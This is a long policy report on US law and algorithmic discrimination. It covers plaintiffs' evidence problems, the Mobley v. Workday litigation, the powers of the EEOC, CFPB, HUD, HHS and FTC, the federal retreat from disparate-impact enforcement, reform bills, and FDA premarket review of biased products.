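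U.S. federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for one year, and longer once someone files a charge, but they do not mention training data or old versions of a model. A vendor that updates its software every few months may have no copy of the version that rejected the plaintiff.

The two arguments are compatible, and the hospital algorithm described earlier supports both. Researchers with access to the data, including Kleinberg's co-author Sendhil Mullainathan, found that cost was the wrong target. The product would still have passed a conventional validity study, because it predicted cost well. Better records would help a plaintiff find a fault like this, but she would also need a judge willing to require the employer to defend the choice of target.

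### What plaintiffs cannot see

A person must suspect discrimination before suing, and most rejected applicants receive no sign that software was involved. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers used AI tools in hiring. It also notes that there has been little litigation, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing about the tools. Finding out late matters because a worker normally has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC.

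An applicant who suspects discrimination knows only her own result. She also needs the results of everyone else who applied, which the employer or its vendor holds. A court can order a defendant to hand them over, but usually only after the judge has found the complaint plausible. The plaintiffs who sued State Farm had no access to its claims data, so they relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders. Regulators can demand records without suing, but Chien and colleagues say that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they documented their systems poorly or because they are holding material back. If records survive for only some years, an investigator may reach a conclusion that the full set would not support.

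Mortgage lending is an exception because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes lenders report data on their applications, including applicants' race and the outcome. Hiring and renting have no comparable reporting requirement. A federal credit union regulator published an analysis of racial disparities in the mortgage data, and applicants who sued Navy Federal in 2023 cited it in their complaint.

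The records may also omit the protected characteristic. Allstate did not keep the race of its policyholders, so when it settled a case about racially discriminatory prices, nobody could identify the affected customers to notify them. Credit law generally forbids lenders outside the mortgage market from collecting data on applicants' race.

When investigators have no record of people's race, they can estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Suppose census figures show that people with a certain surname are as likely to be Black as white, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the person's neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the odds become 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the person is Black rather than white. Meta agreed to use a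 version of this method, with added privacy protection, when it settled with the Justice Department over housing ads.

Errors in these estimates tend to hide disparities. Suppose a tool selects 20% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, and the groups are the same size. If the estimates put a random fifth of each group in the other group, the investigator will measure rates of 19% and 16%. The ratio becomes 0.84, and a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. If the errors are related to who is selected, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the real one, and the defendant's expert will point this out.

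Finally, the plaintiff must connect the disparity to a particular practice, which is hard when one score feeds into another. SafeRent's tenant score used credit history. The renters who sued argued that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have poor credit for historical reasons, and that credit history mattered less for people with vouchers because a public agency guaranteed much of their rent. Chien and colleagues call this pattern cascading bias. They found no established method for measuring how much each score in such a chain adds to the final gap.

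### Finding the better model

Computer scientists have found that many different models can predict the same outcome almost equally well, which they call the Rashomon effect. This is encouraging for a plaintiff who needs to find a less discriminatory alternative. Models with similar accuracy can produce quite different gaps between groups, so a fairer one may well exist.

Proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists in a particular case takes more work. Chien and colleagues list this first among five research gaps, followed by cascading bias, the measurement of disparate impact, withheld information and missing data on protected characteristics. They say that current techniques either train a single "fair" model, often losing some accuracy, or search through large numbers of models with no guarantee of finding the best compromise. The homeowners suing State Farm did not have the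 company's data, so they could only ask in their complaint whether a less discriminatory way to process claims was available.

The parties may also disagree about what "equally good" means. In the hospital study, the model that predicted chronic conditions selected far more Black patients than the cost model but was worse at identifying expensive patients. A court that judged the models by how well they predicted cost would reject the fairer one. If a target reflects past discrimination, judging alternatives by how well they predict it brings that discrimination into the last step of the case too.

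### *Mobley v. Workday*

One lawsuit has run into nearly all these obstacles. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. Suing the vendor spared him from bringing a separate case against each employer. But Title VII and the other employment statutes apply mainly to employers, and none of the jobs were at Workday.

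Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. In July 2024 she accepted the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. She reasoned that an employer that hands over a traditional task, such as rejecting applicants, makes the outside firm its agent for that task. Mobley had plausibly alleged that this happened, describing one rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. A program that only sorted applicants by the employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet can, would not make its seller an agent.

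The judge rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers. She also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, which left disparate impact at the centre of the case. Her ruling that Workday could be liable as an agent decided only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough, and it does not bind other judges. Courts have disagreed about vendors in housing cases. In 2023, a judge in Massachusetts let renters proceed against SafeRent, while a judge in Connecticut ruled after a trial that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act for its criminal-record screening, largely because landlords chose the settings and made the decisions.

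On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action, a group lawsuit that covers only people who sign up. Courts apply a lenient test at this stage, mainly to decide whether to notify others who may have the same claim. She reasoned that applicants over 40 shared a central question, which was whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged them. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. More than 15,000 people joined the collective action.

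Workday then tried to remove claims under California law, arguing that the state's rules did not cover people outside California who applied for jobs outside California. At a hearing in June 2026, the judge called the argument "odd". Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports her concern that the argument would expose the company to the laws of every state and country where people applied. On 22 June, she ruled that California law could apply because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there.

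In the same ruling, the judge allowed a claim that the software violates the ADA by screening out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal.

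The plaintiffs now want to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as nationwide class actions. Unlike a collective action, a class action of this kind normally includes everyone affected unless they opt out. The proposed classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective as well (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

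Workday mainly argues that these people have too little in common. The lawsuit concerns three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third points recruiters to past applicants. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. In its view, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

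That argument has force because of *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, and the Court saw no common explanation for them. A shared algorithm could provide one if it worked in much the same way for every employer.

Workday also argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people in the age collective, which is open only to people whom the AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". Applicants can hardly prove that they were scored, since only Workday and the employers know which features were on. The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. The missing ages are a serious weakness in an age case, though the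 plaintiffs might estimate them from details such as graduation dates.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so one would expect this whether or not the software was biased. A test for bias would compare the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants at employers that used a feature with the gap at employers that did not.

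Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), and few people could afford the experts for a case like this. On appeal, Workday could also cite the decisions in Chicago and Atlanta that bar applicants from bringing age claims based on disparate impact. Those decisions do not bind a court in California but could persuade one. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday actually acted as an agent for any employer, or whether its software put any group at a disadvantage.

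## Could existing agencies do the job?

A federal agency can demand records at the start of an investigation, without first persuading a judge that its complaint is plausible or gathering thousands of people into a class. A rejected applicant may spend years trying to get the same records. Five federal agencies have powers that cover algorithmic discrimination: the EEOC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

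| Agency | How it gets evidence | Rules it can make | Money it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC (employment) | Investigates complaints from workers or its own commissioners; issues subpoenas | Binding under the ADA and ADEA, only advisory under Title VII | Back pay and capped damages, by settlement or through a court; no fines |
| CFPB (credit) | Examines large banks and some other lenders; demands documents | Binding under the ECOA | Refunds, and fines for each day of a violation |
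| HUD (housing) | Investigates complaints or opens its own; issues subpoenas | Binding under the Fair Housing Act | Damages and fines, through its own judges or a court |
| HHS (health care) | Inspects the records of organisations that receive its money | Binding under Title VI and the Affordable Care Act | Can cut off federal funds |
| FTC (commerce generally) | Demands documents, written answers and testimony | Binding, after an unusually slow procedure | Fines mainly for breaking an earlier order or rule |

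### What the agencies have done about algorithms

The EEOC's clearest case concerned iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified Americans. One applicant found out by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later one. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000. The case was easy because someone had written the age limits into the program, and changing the birth date exposed them. In 2024 the EEOC also filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley's argument that Title VII can cover a vendor such as Workday.

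The EEOC can bring few cases of any kind. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits alleging discrimination in the year to September 2026, plus at least a dozen to enforce subpoenas. By comparison, Workday reported 1.1 billion rejections in Mobley's case.

HUD charged Meta over its housing advertisements in 2019, and the Justice Department later took the case to court. Advertisers' targeting was part of the problem, but Meta's delivery system also chose which eligible users saw an advertisement, and it could show the advertisement mostly to one sex or race even when the advertiser had picked a mixed audience. Meta settled in 2022, paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, and built a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the gap between those two groups was to be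 no more than 10% for sex on 91.7% of the larger advertisements, and no more than 10% for estimated race on 81.0% of them. Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. The penalty was trivial for a company with revenue of more than $116 billion that year, but the settlement set a measurable standard for a system while it was running, which few lawsuits do.

The CFPB has acted on algorithms mostly through rules. In 2024, it and five other agencies finalized a rule on software that estimates home values. Mortgage lenders that use the software must have controls to ensure accurate estimates, prevent manipulation of data and comply with anti-discrimination law. The rule, which took effect in October 2025, lets each lender decide which controls are good enough.

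The HHS rule covers more kinds of software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by health organisations that receive federal money, and in 2024 HHS applied the ban expressly to "patient care decision support tools", from paper flowcharts to machine learning. Since May 2025 hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These duties would cover the old lung-function formulas, which used race openly. They would not cover a tool that used none of these characteristics but reproduced a racial gap by relying on past spending, although the general ban still would. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the part on decision tools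 in place.

The FTC's main case was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to identify people staff had previously suspected of theft. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that false matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy before using it. Staff followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. Besides the five-year ban, the 2023 settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The company paid no fine. It closed its last shops in October 2025.

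### Could the FTC fill the gaps?

Equality law gave Rite Aid's customers little help, because the part of the Civil Rights Act that protects customers covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but not most shops. The FTC could act anyway, because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair practices in almost any trade. Selbst and Barocas, who doubted in 2016 that employment law would catch faulty hiring models, argue in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the FTC should routinely use this power against discriminatory AI.

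Supporters of FTC enforcement point first to products outside jobs, housing and credit. If a phone's voice recognition works badly for people with certain accents, those buyers have paid for something that fails them, and no anti-discrimination statute helps. Supporters also point to vendors, because the anti-discrimination statutes were aimed at decision-makers, who at the time rarely bought their decisions from someone else. The FTC can also act on a likely injury before it happens, does not have to satisfy the rules on who may sue, and is not bound by a customer's agreement to arbitrate. The full version of *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* adds business practices that make discrimination more likely without being discriminatory themselves, which might include selling a hiring tool that nobody has tested for bias.

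The FTC Act exempts banks and does not cover most non-profit organisations, including many hospitals. The FTC could have pursued the company that sold the cost-based hospital software, but not a non-profit hospital that used it. This reach is narrower than the one described in The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), which reports that the two scholars think the FTC could act against any organisation that uses AI to discriminate, including lenders.

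To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show three things, and the hospital software is a useful test of them.

1. **The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.** Sicker patients missed extra care, which is plainly substantial. Selbst and Barocas think the same is true of a lost job or loan. For a phone that works badly, they rely on the FTC's ability to add up many small injuries.
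2. **Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.** Patients did not choose the software or know that it existed. Even where people do choose a product, they can hardly compare bias between sellers that do not test for it.
3. **Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.** The vendor would say that its software helped hospitals find patients who needed nurses.

The third condition gives Selbst and Barocas the most trouble. They call cost-benefit analysis "simply incoherent" when applied to discrimination, and say that benefits to most consumers cannot excuse discrimination against a minority. Congress requires the FTC to weigh benefits against harms, though their objection may be ethically sound. Their better argument is that in discrimination cases the FTC has asked whether the harm was strictly necessary to achieve the benefit. The hospital software fails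 that test, because a model trained on health instead of cost would still have found patients who needed nurses and would have included many more Black patients among them. A model whose disparity could be reduced only by making it less accurate would be harder to condemn. The FTC would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, without guidance from the Act.

The unfairness test also differs from disparate impact. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a study of lending (UDAP stands for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices"), argues that the two have different structures and moral foundations, although some regulators have treated them as alike. A practice can be unfair even if it hurts every group equally, and a statistical gap between groups may not involve an injury the FTC would call substantial.

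Selbst and Barocas want the FTC to follow the approach it took to data security, where it published guidance, sued over the worst practices and let the settlements build up into something like a body of case law. The FTC could then begin with cases on which almost everyone agrees, without first defining fairness. But a settlement shows only what one company would accept. Because Rite Aid settled, no judge ruled on whether the FTC had applied the unfairness test correctly in that case.

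### The legal objections

One objection is that "unfair" does not mean "discriminatory". Two FTC commissioners dissented on this point when the agency accused a group of car dealers of charging Black and Latino customers more. The CFPB has a similar power over unfair practices in finance, and in March 2022 it told its examiners that discrimination could be unfair. Business groups sued, and in September 2023 a federal court in Texas held that the CFPB had exceeded its authority (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority*, 2026). Opponents say that Congress had already dealt with lending discrimination in separate laws, with their own lists of protected characteristics and defences. Supporters answer that a practice can break two laws at once. The opponents' argument is weaker for a phone or a software vendor that no equality statute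 covers, unless Congress left those out on purpose.

Another objection relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. TechFreedom (2022), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, raised it against FTC plans for rules on commercial surveillance, which included questions about algorithmic discrimination. The FTC never proposed a rule. When the CFPB appealed against the Texas ruling, the Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, filed a brief (described in its *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*) arguing that the doctrine is for extraordinary cases in which an agency claims a transformative new power, and that a change to an examiners' manual is not such a case.

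The newest objection is to the FTC Act itself. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the FTC. Slaughter had argued for using the agency's powers against harmful algorithms in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*. Chief Justice Roberts called unfair or deceptive practices a "startlingly abstract idea" for an agency to define. Justice Gorsuch went further and seemed to doubt that Congress could hand over so much power. Neither remark was necessary to the decision. Jeff Sovern, a law professor quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, replied that Congress did give guidance when it wrote the three conditions into the statute.

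Selbst and Barocas have the better reading of the Act's text, but a challenge to a broad FTC rule on algorithmic bias would probably do well before the current Supreme Court. The FTC would face much less legal risk if it sued one vendor for an obvious and avoidable injury.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It directs every federal agency to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review pending cases, existing court settlements and regulations that rely on it. The FTC and the CFPB are among the agencies listed as having to review their cases. The Attorney General must also look for ways to challenge state laws that impose this kind of liability.

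Trump's reasons are partly constitutional and partly practical. He argues that the doctrine creates an almost irrebuttable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, so firms balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, which he considers discrimination in itself. He also says that employers have abandoned useful job tests for fear of being sued, which hurts applicants who would have done well on them. Some lawyers had made similar arguments before the order. Somin's *Disparate Impact As a Non-Delegation Violation and Major Question* criticised the Biden administration for extending the doctrine to new areas such as pollution and broadband.

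The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, titled its reply *Trump's Executive Order: Fundamentally Misunderstanding the Law*. The critics are right about the presumption, since a disparity alone does not win a Title VII case. The worry about racial balancing is more serious, since the Supreme Court has voiced it too. But that worry supports giving employers room to justify their tests, which Title VII already does.

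An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect depends on what each agency had the power to withdraw.

**Credit.** The CFPB went furthest in abandoning disparate impact. Its Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026 and now maintains that the ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026)). The rule took effect on 21 July. By then the CFPB had told Congress that it was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. An examiner who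 follows that policy would have no reason to compare a credit model's approval rates by race.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed the second on 29 October 2026, and the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, describes their complaint in Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They also object to the CFPB's narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and its restrictions on lending programmes meant for disadvantaged groups. The ECOA is the most vulnerable of the main statutes because it does not mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows such claims. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could still reject the CFPB's view. But the ECOA protects a lender that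 follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a lender that stops testing its models now may never be held liable for the results.

**Employment.** The EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints and voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that blanket bans on people with records could be discriminatory. Its plan to rescind the *Uniform Guidelines* has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 8 December 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff each year (NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026)). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have exposed a biased screening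 tool directly, but they helped the agency decide where to investigate.

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, requested the June 2026 opinion on Title VII, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. The Justice Department summarised it as finding the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they pushed employers to discriminate by race. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, said it would let businesses hire on performance. The department also says that a plaintiff must both prove that a practice caused a disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller disparity. Under the statute, the plaintiff needs an alternative only if the employer has first justified its practice. That change would be severe in cases about software, because the plaintiff would have to build a better model before the employer had defended its own.

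The opinion has left employers unsure whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). If they stop, applicants can still sue them. If they test and then change a tool because its results differ by race, the federal government may accuse them of discrimination.

**Housing, health and federal funding.** HUD withdrew guidance on tenant-screening software and digital advertising in 2025, and in January 2026 it proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule. Private plaintiffs can still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its ban on disparate impact by organisations it funds. That ban is harder to replace because only the government could enforce it, as individuals cannot sue for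 disparate impact under Title VI. Also in December 2025, HHS proposed dropping a requirement that makers of certified health-record software disclose how they developed and tested their predictive tools.

Everyone agrees that rules like iTutorGroup's are still unlawful, and the government could still bring a similar case. But federal agencies have stopped looking for learned bias, which accounts for most of the bias in modern software.

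### Proposals to strengthen the agencies

In 2023, Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution think tank, published the most detailed plan for improving the present system, *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. According to the plan, many agencies cannot require companies to keep their data and code, cannot demand them, or have no staff who could examine them. Engler proposes that Congress give a list of agencies two new powers.

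With the first, an agency could issue subpoenas for the data, code, trained models and documents behind any system that significantly affects its field, and could question the people who built it. The subpoenas would reach developers as well as deployers. With the second, an agency could classify a type of software as critical and make binding rules for it. The agency would have to show that:

- the software poses a risk to people's access to health care, opportunities such as jobs and housing, or essential services
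- all the products of that type together affect a large number of people, perhaps 500,000, or more than a quarter of a particular group
- the software influences decisions that the agency already regulates

The rules could then require testing before and during use, explanations, correction of wrong data, a human alternative, or storage of old models, and could ban unjustified disparate impact. CV-screening software would easily qualify. The EEOC could compel a vendor to keep the version that rejected an applicant, which no federal rule clearly requires now. HHS could have demanded the hospital software's training data without waiting for a hospital to share it with academics, though an examiner would still have had to think to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

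Engler acknowledges his plan's weaknesses. He thinks it would be better to rewrite every civil-rights and consumer law to account for algorithms, but doubts that Congress would do it. His rules would always come after the software they govern, and they would come slowly. He cites a government review of sixteen rulemakings that took an average of four years, a full presidential term. New powers would also be of little use to an agency without staff who understand the models. Congress has not enacted the plan.

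A different approach is to extend the disparate-impact test to automated decisions in every important field, and to developers as well as deployers. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey first introduced in 2024, would come close to that. It would forbid companies to sell or use algorithms that cause unjustified disparate impact in areas such as work, housing, credit and health care. Developers and deployers would have to evaluate systems before use and every year afterwards, with independent auditors where harm seemed plausible. They would report to the FTC but not need its approval. State attorneys general and individuals could also sue.

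The Algorithmic Accountability Act, an older and milder bill from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, would have the FTC require large companies to assess the effects of systems that make critical decisions and submit summaries, some of which the public could see. It would not ban disparate impact, so under the bill a company could report a disparity and keep using the system.

| Proposal | Main change | Who could enforce it | Status |
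|---|---|---|---|
| Engler's plan (2023) | Subpoenas and software rules for existing agencies | The agency for each field | Not enacted |
| AI Civil Rights Act | General ban on unjustified disparate impact by algorithms, plus audits | FTC, states and individuals | Reintroduced December 2025, not enacted |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Compulsory impact assessments | FTC and states | Introduced in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, not enacted |

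Both bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Expertise, gaps and politics

The case for leaving the work with sectoral agencies is strongest where bias depends on context. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, observes that racial bias is a critical problem in airport facial recognition but irrelevant to software that balances a power grid. A regulator who knows hospitals is more likely to ask whether spending is a good measure of illness, and one who knows hiring will distrust managers' appraisals. Engler adds that people and software usually make these decisions together. If a recruiter rejects half the applicants whom a program recommends, a separate algorithm regulator would have authority over one part of the decision and the EEOC over the other.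 Over time, the new regulator would take over more of the EEOC's work.

Engler would therefore avoid both creating a central agency and relying on the FTC alone. But sectoral agencies leave gaps, as in Selbst and Barocas's phone example, and the same vendor may sell similar scoring software to employers, landlords and insurers. Each agency would then need its own experts to examine much the same model. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who proposed an FDA for algorithms, objected to dividing the work because of this inefficiency. In theory, the FTC can cover many of the gaps, though with more legal risk than an agency enforcing a statute written for the purpose. Shared technical staff would reduce the duplication without a new regulator, and Engler suggests something similar.

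Changes of government are a bigger problem. In four years, the CFPB has gone from treating discrimination as an unfair practice to denying that the main credit statute covers unintentional discrimination. The administration tried to halt the CFPB's funding in 2025, and three federal judges have ruled against it (Berry (2026), *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). In December 2025, Trump told the FTC's chair to explain when state laws that make developers alter an AI model's truthful output conflict with the FTC Act. Selbst and Barocas valued the Act's flexibility, but their opponents can use it too.

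Engler's plan would not solve this. To prevent overlap, he would give one agency exclusive power over each type of critical software, so if its leaders lost interest, no other agency could write its own rules. The AI Civil Rights Act would do better here, because individuals and states could sue whatever the federal government's position. Mobley's private suit has continued throughout the retreat for the same reason. But private suits are still slow, and plaintiffs lack information. A duty to keep and disclose records would help them more than another enforcement agency that might not act.

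An approval agency would answer to the same president as the EEOC, and the president could appoint people willing to approve almost anything. But if the agency did nothing, companies awaiting approval could not sell their products, whereas software stays in use when the EEOC stops investigating.

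## How does the FDA control products, and how has it handled bias in them?

The FDA is part of HHS and regulates drugs, medical devices and most food. Congress gradually gave it the power to demand evidence before a product goes on sale, usually acting after a product had killed or injured people.

### How Congress built the system

In 1937 S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, and the FDA could seize the stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before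 they sold a new drug. They could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

The next change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to let it onto the American market. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Congress extended review before sale to medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women.

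### From intended use to recall

The FDA first looks at a product's intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for. A finger sensor that measures blood oxygen is a medical device if the company sells it for monitoring patients. A similar sensor sold for sport or general fitness can fall under the FDA's "general wellness" policy and avoid review. The FDA revised that policy in January 2026, along with its policy on software that advises doctors, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) explains.

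In 2016, Congress also removed administrative software for health-care facilities from the FDA's jurisdiction, including software for "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness". The cost-based hospital algorithm closely fits that description, so it probably falls outside the authority of the agency that reformers want to copy.

A device's risk class largely determines which of three routes a company takes next. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, and most of them need no review. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including pulse oximeters and most medical AI. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as heart valves.

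| Route | What the company must show | Submissions, fiscal 2025 | Time to a decision | Standard fee, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale | 4,151 | 139 days on average (fiscal 2024) | $28,653 |
| De Novo request | No comparable device exists, but the FDA's standard controls, or rules written for the device, make it reasonably safe and effective | 69 | Target of 150 days for 70% of requests, not counting time the company spends answering questions | $191,020 |
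| Premarket approval (PMA) | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective | 90 | 302 days on average (fiscal 2023) | $636,732 |

The counts and times come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, and the fees from its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, and small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee. Only about 2% of these submissions went through full approval, and some of those were for major changes to devices the FDA had already approved. In 2025, the FDA authorised 3,238 devices through 510(k) and approved 41 through PMA, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

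Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the 1938 Act, a company picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that its own product has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the differences do not raise new kinds of safety questions and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company often needs no trial on patients, and the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. This process can pass a fault from one device to the next, because a new device that is as inaccurate on dark skin as its predicate is, in the ordinary sense, equivalent to it.

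The FDA's refusal rate varies by field. According to its *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), the cardiovascular office found 48 of 356 devices from fiscal 2025 not equivalent, while the surgical office found 11 of 544 not equivalent. Of the 69 PMA applications from fiscal 2023 that did not go to outside advisers, 14 received a "not approvable" decision.

Drugs go through a longer process. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks to begin trials on people and may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, usually assigned at random. FDA staff then analyse the company's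 data themselves before deciding whether to approve the drug.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout, so if the evidence is unclear, the product stays off the market. The company also pays for the studies and a review fee, which was about $4.7 million for a new drug with clinical data in fiscal 2026. Taxpayers fund part of the review. The FDA collected about $420 million in device fees in fiscal 2025. Congress must renew those fees every five years, and the current authority expires on 30 September 2027, according to a public meeting notice from the FDA (2026).

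The FDA also reviews the label, which sets out the intended use, instructions and warnings. Doctors may use a product for another purpose, known as off-label use, but the company generally may not promote that use.

Once a product is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on others to report problems. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them, and hospitals have similar duties. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. To order a device recall, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death, so the burden of proof has largely moved to the agency.

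Injury reports are a poor way to find a disparity. If an oximeter reads 94% when a patient's true oxygen saturation is 87%, the reading looks acceptable, so the nurse has no reason to file a report.

### When a drug works differently for different people

In 1977 the FDA advised drug companies to leave women who could become pregnant out of early trials, which discouraged companies from collecting evidence that would have exposed some disparities. It reversed this policy in 1993. Since 1998 companies applying to sell a new drug have had to present safety and effectiveness data by sex, age and race.

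Zolpidem, a sleeping pill sold as Ambien, shows what the old approach could miss. The FDA approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. In 2013, 21 years later, the agency cut the recommended starting dose for women from 10 to 5 milligrams because they clear the drug more slowly. Eight hours after a 10-milligram dose, about 15% of women and 3% of men still had enough in their blood to impair driving.

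Even when data on each group are required, a trial may be too small to show whether a drug works differently across groups. A trial with equal numbers of men and women that is just large enough to detect the drug's average benefit would need about four times as many patients to detect a difference between the sexes as large as that benefit. The problem is worse for a group that makes up only a tenth of the trial. A drug can therefore meet the legal standard while its effect on a minority remains uncertain.

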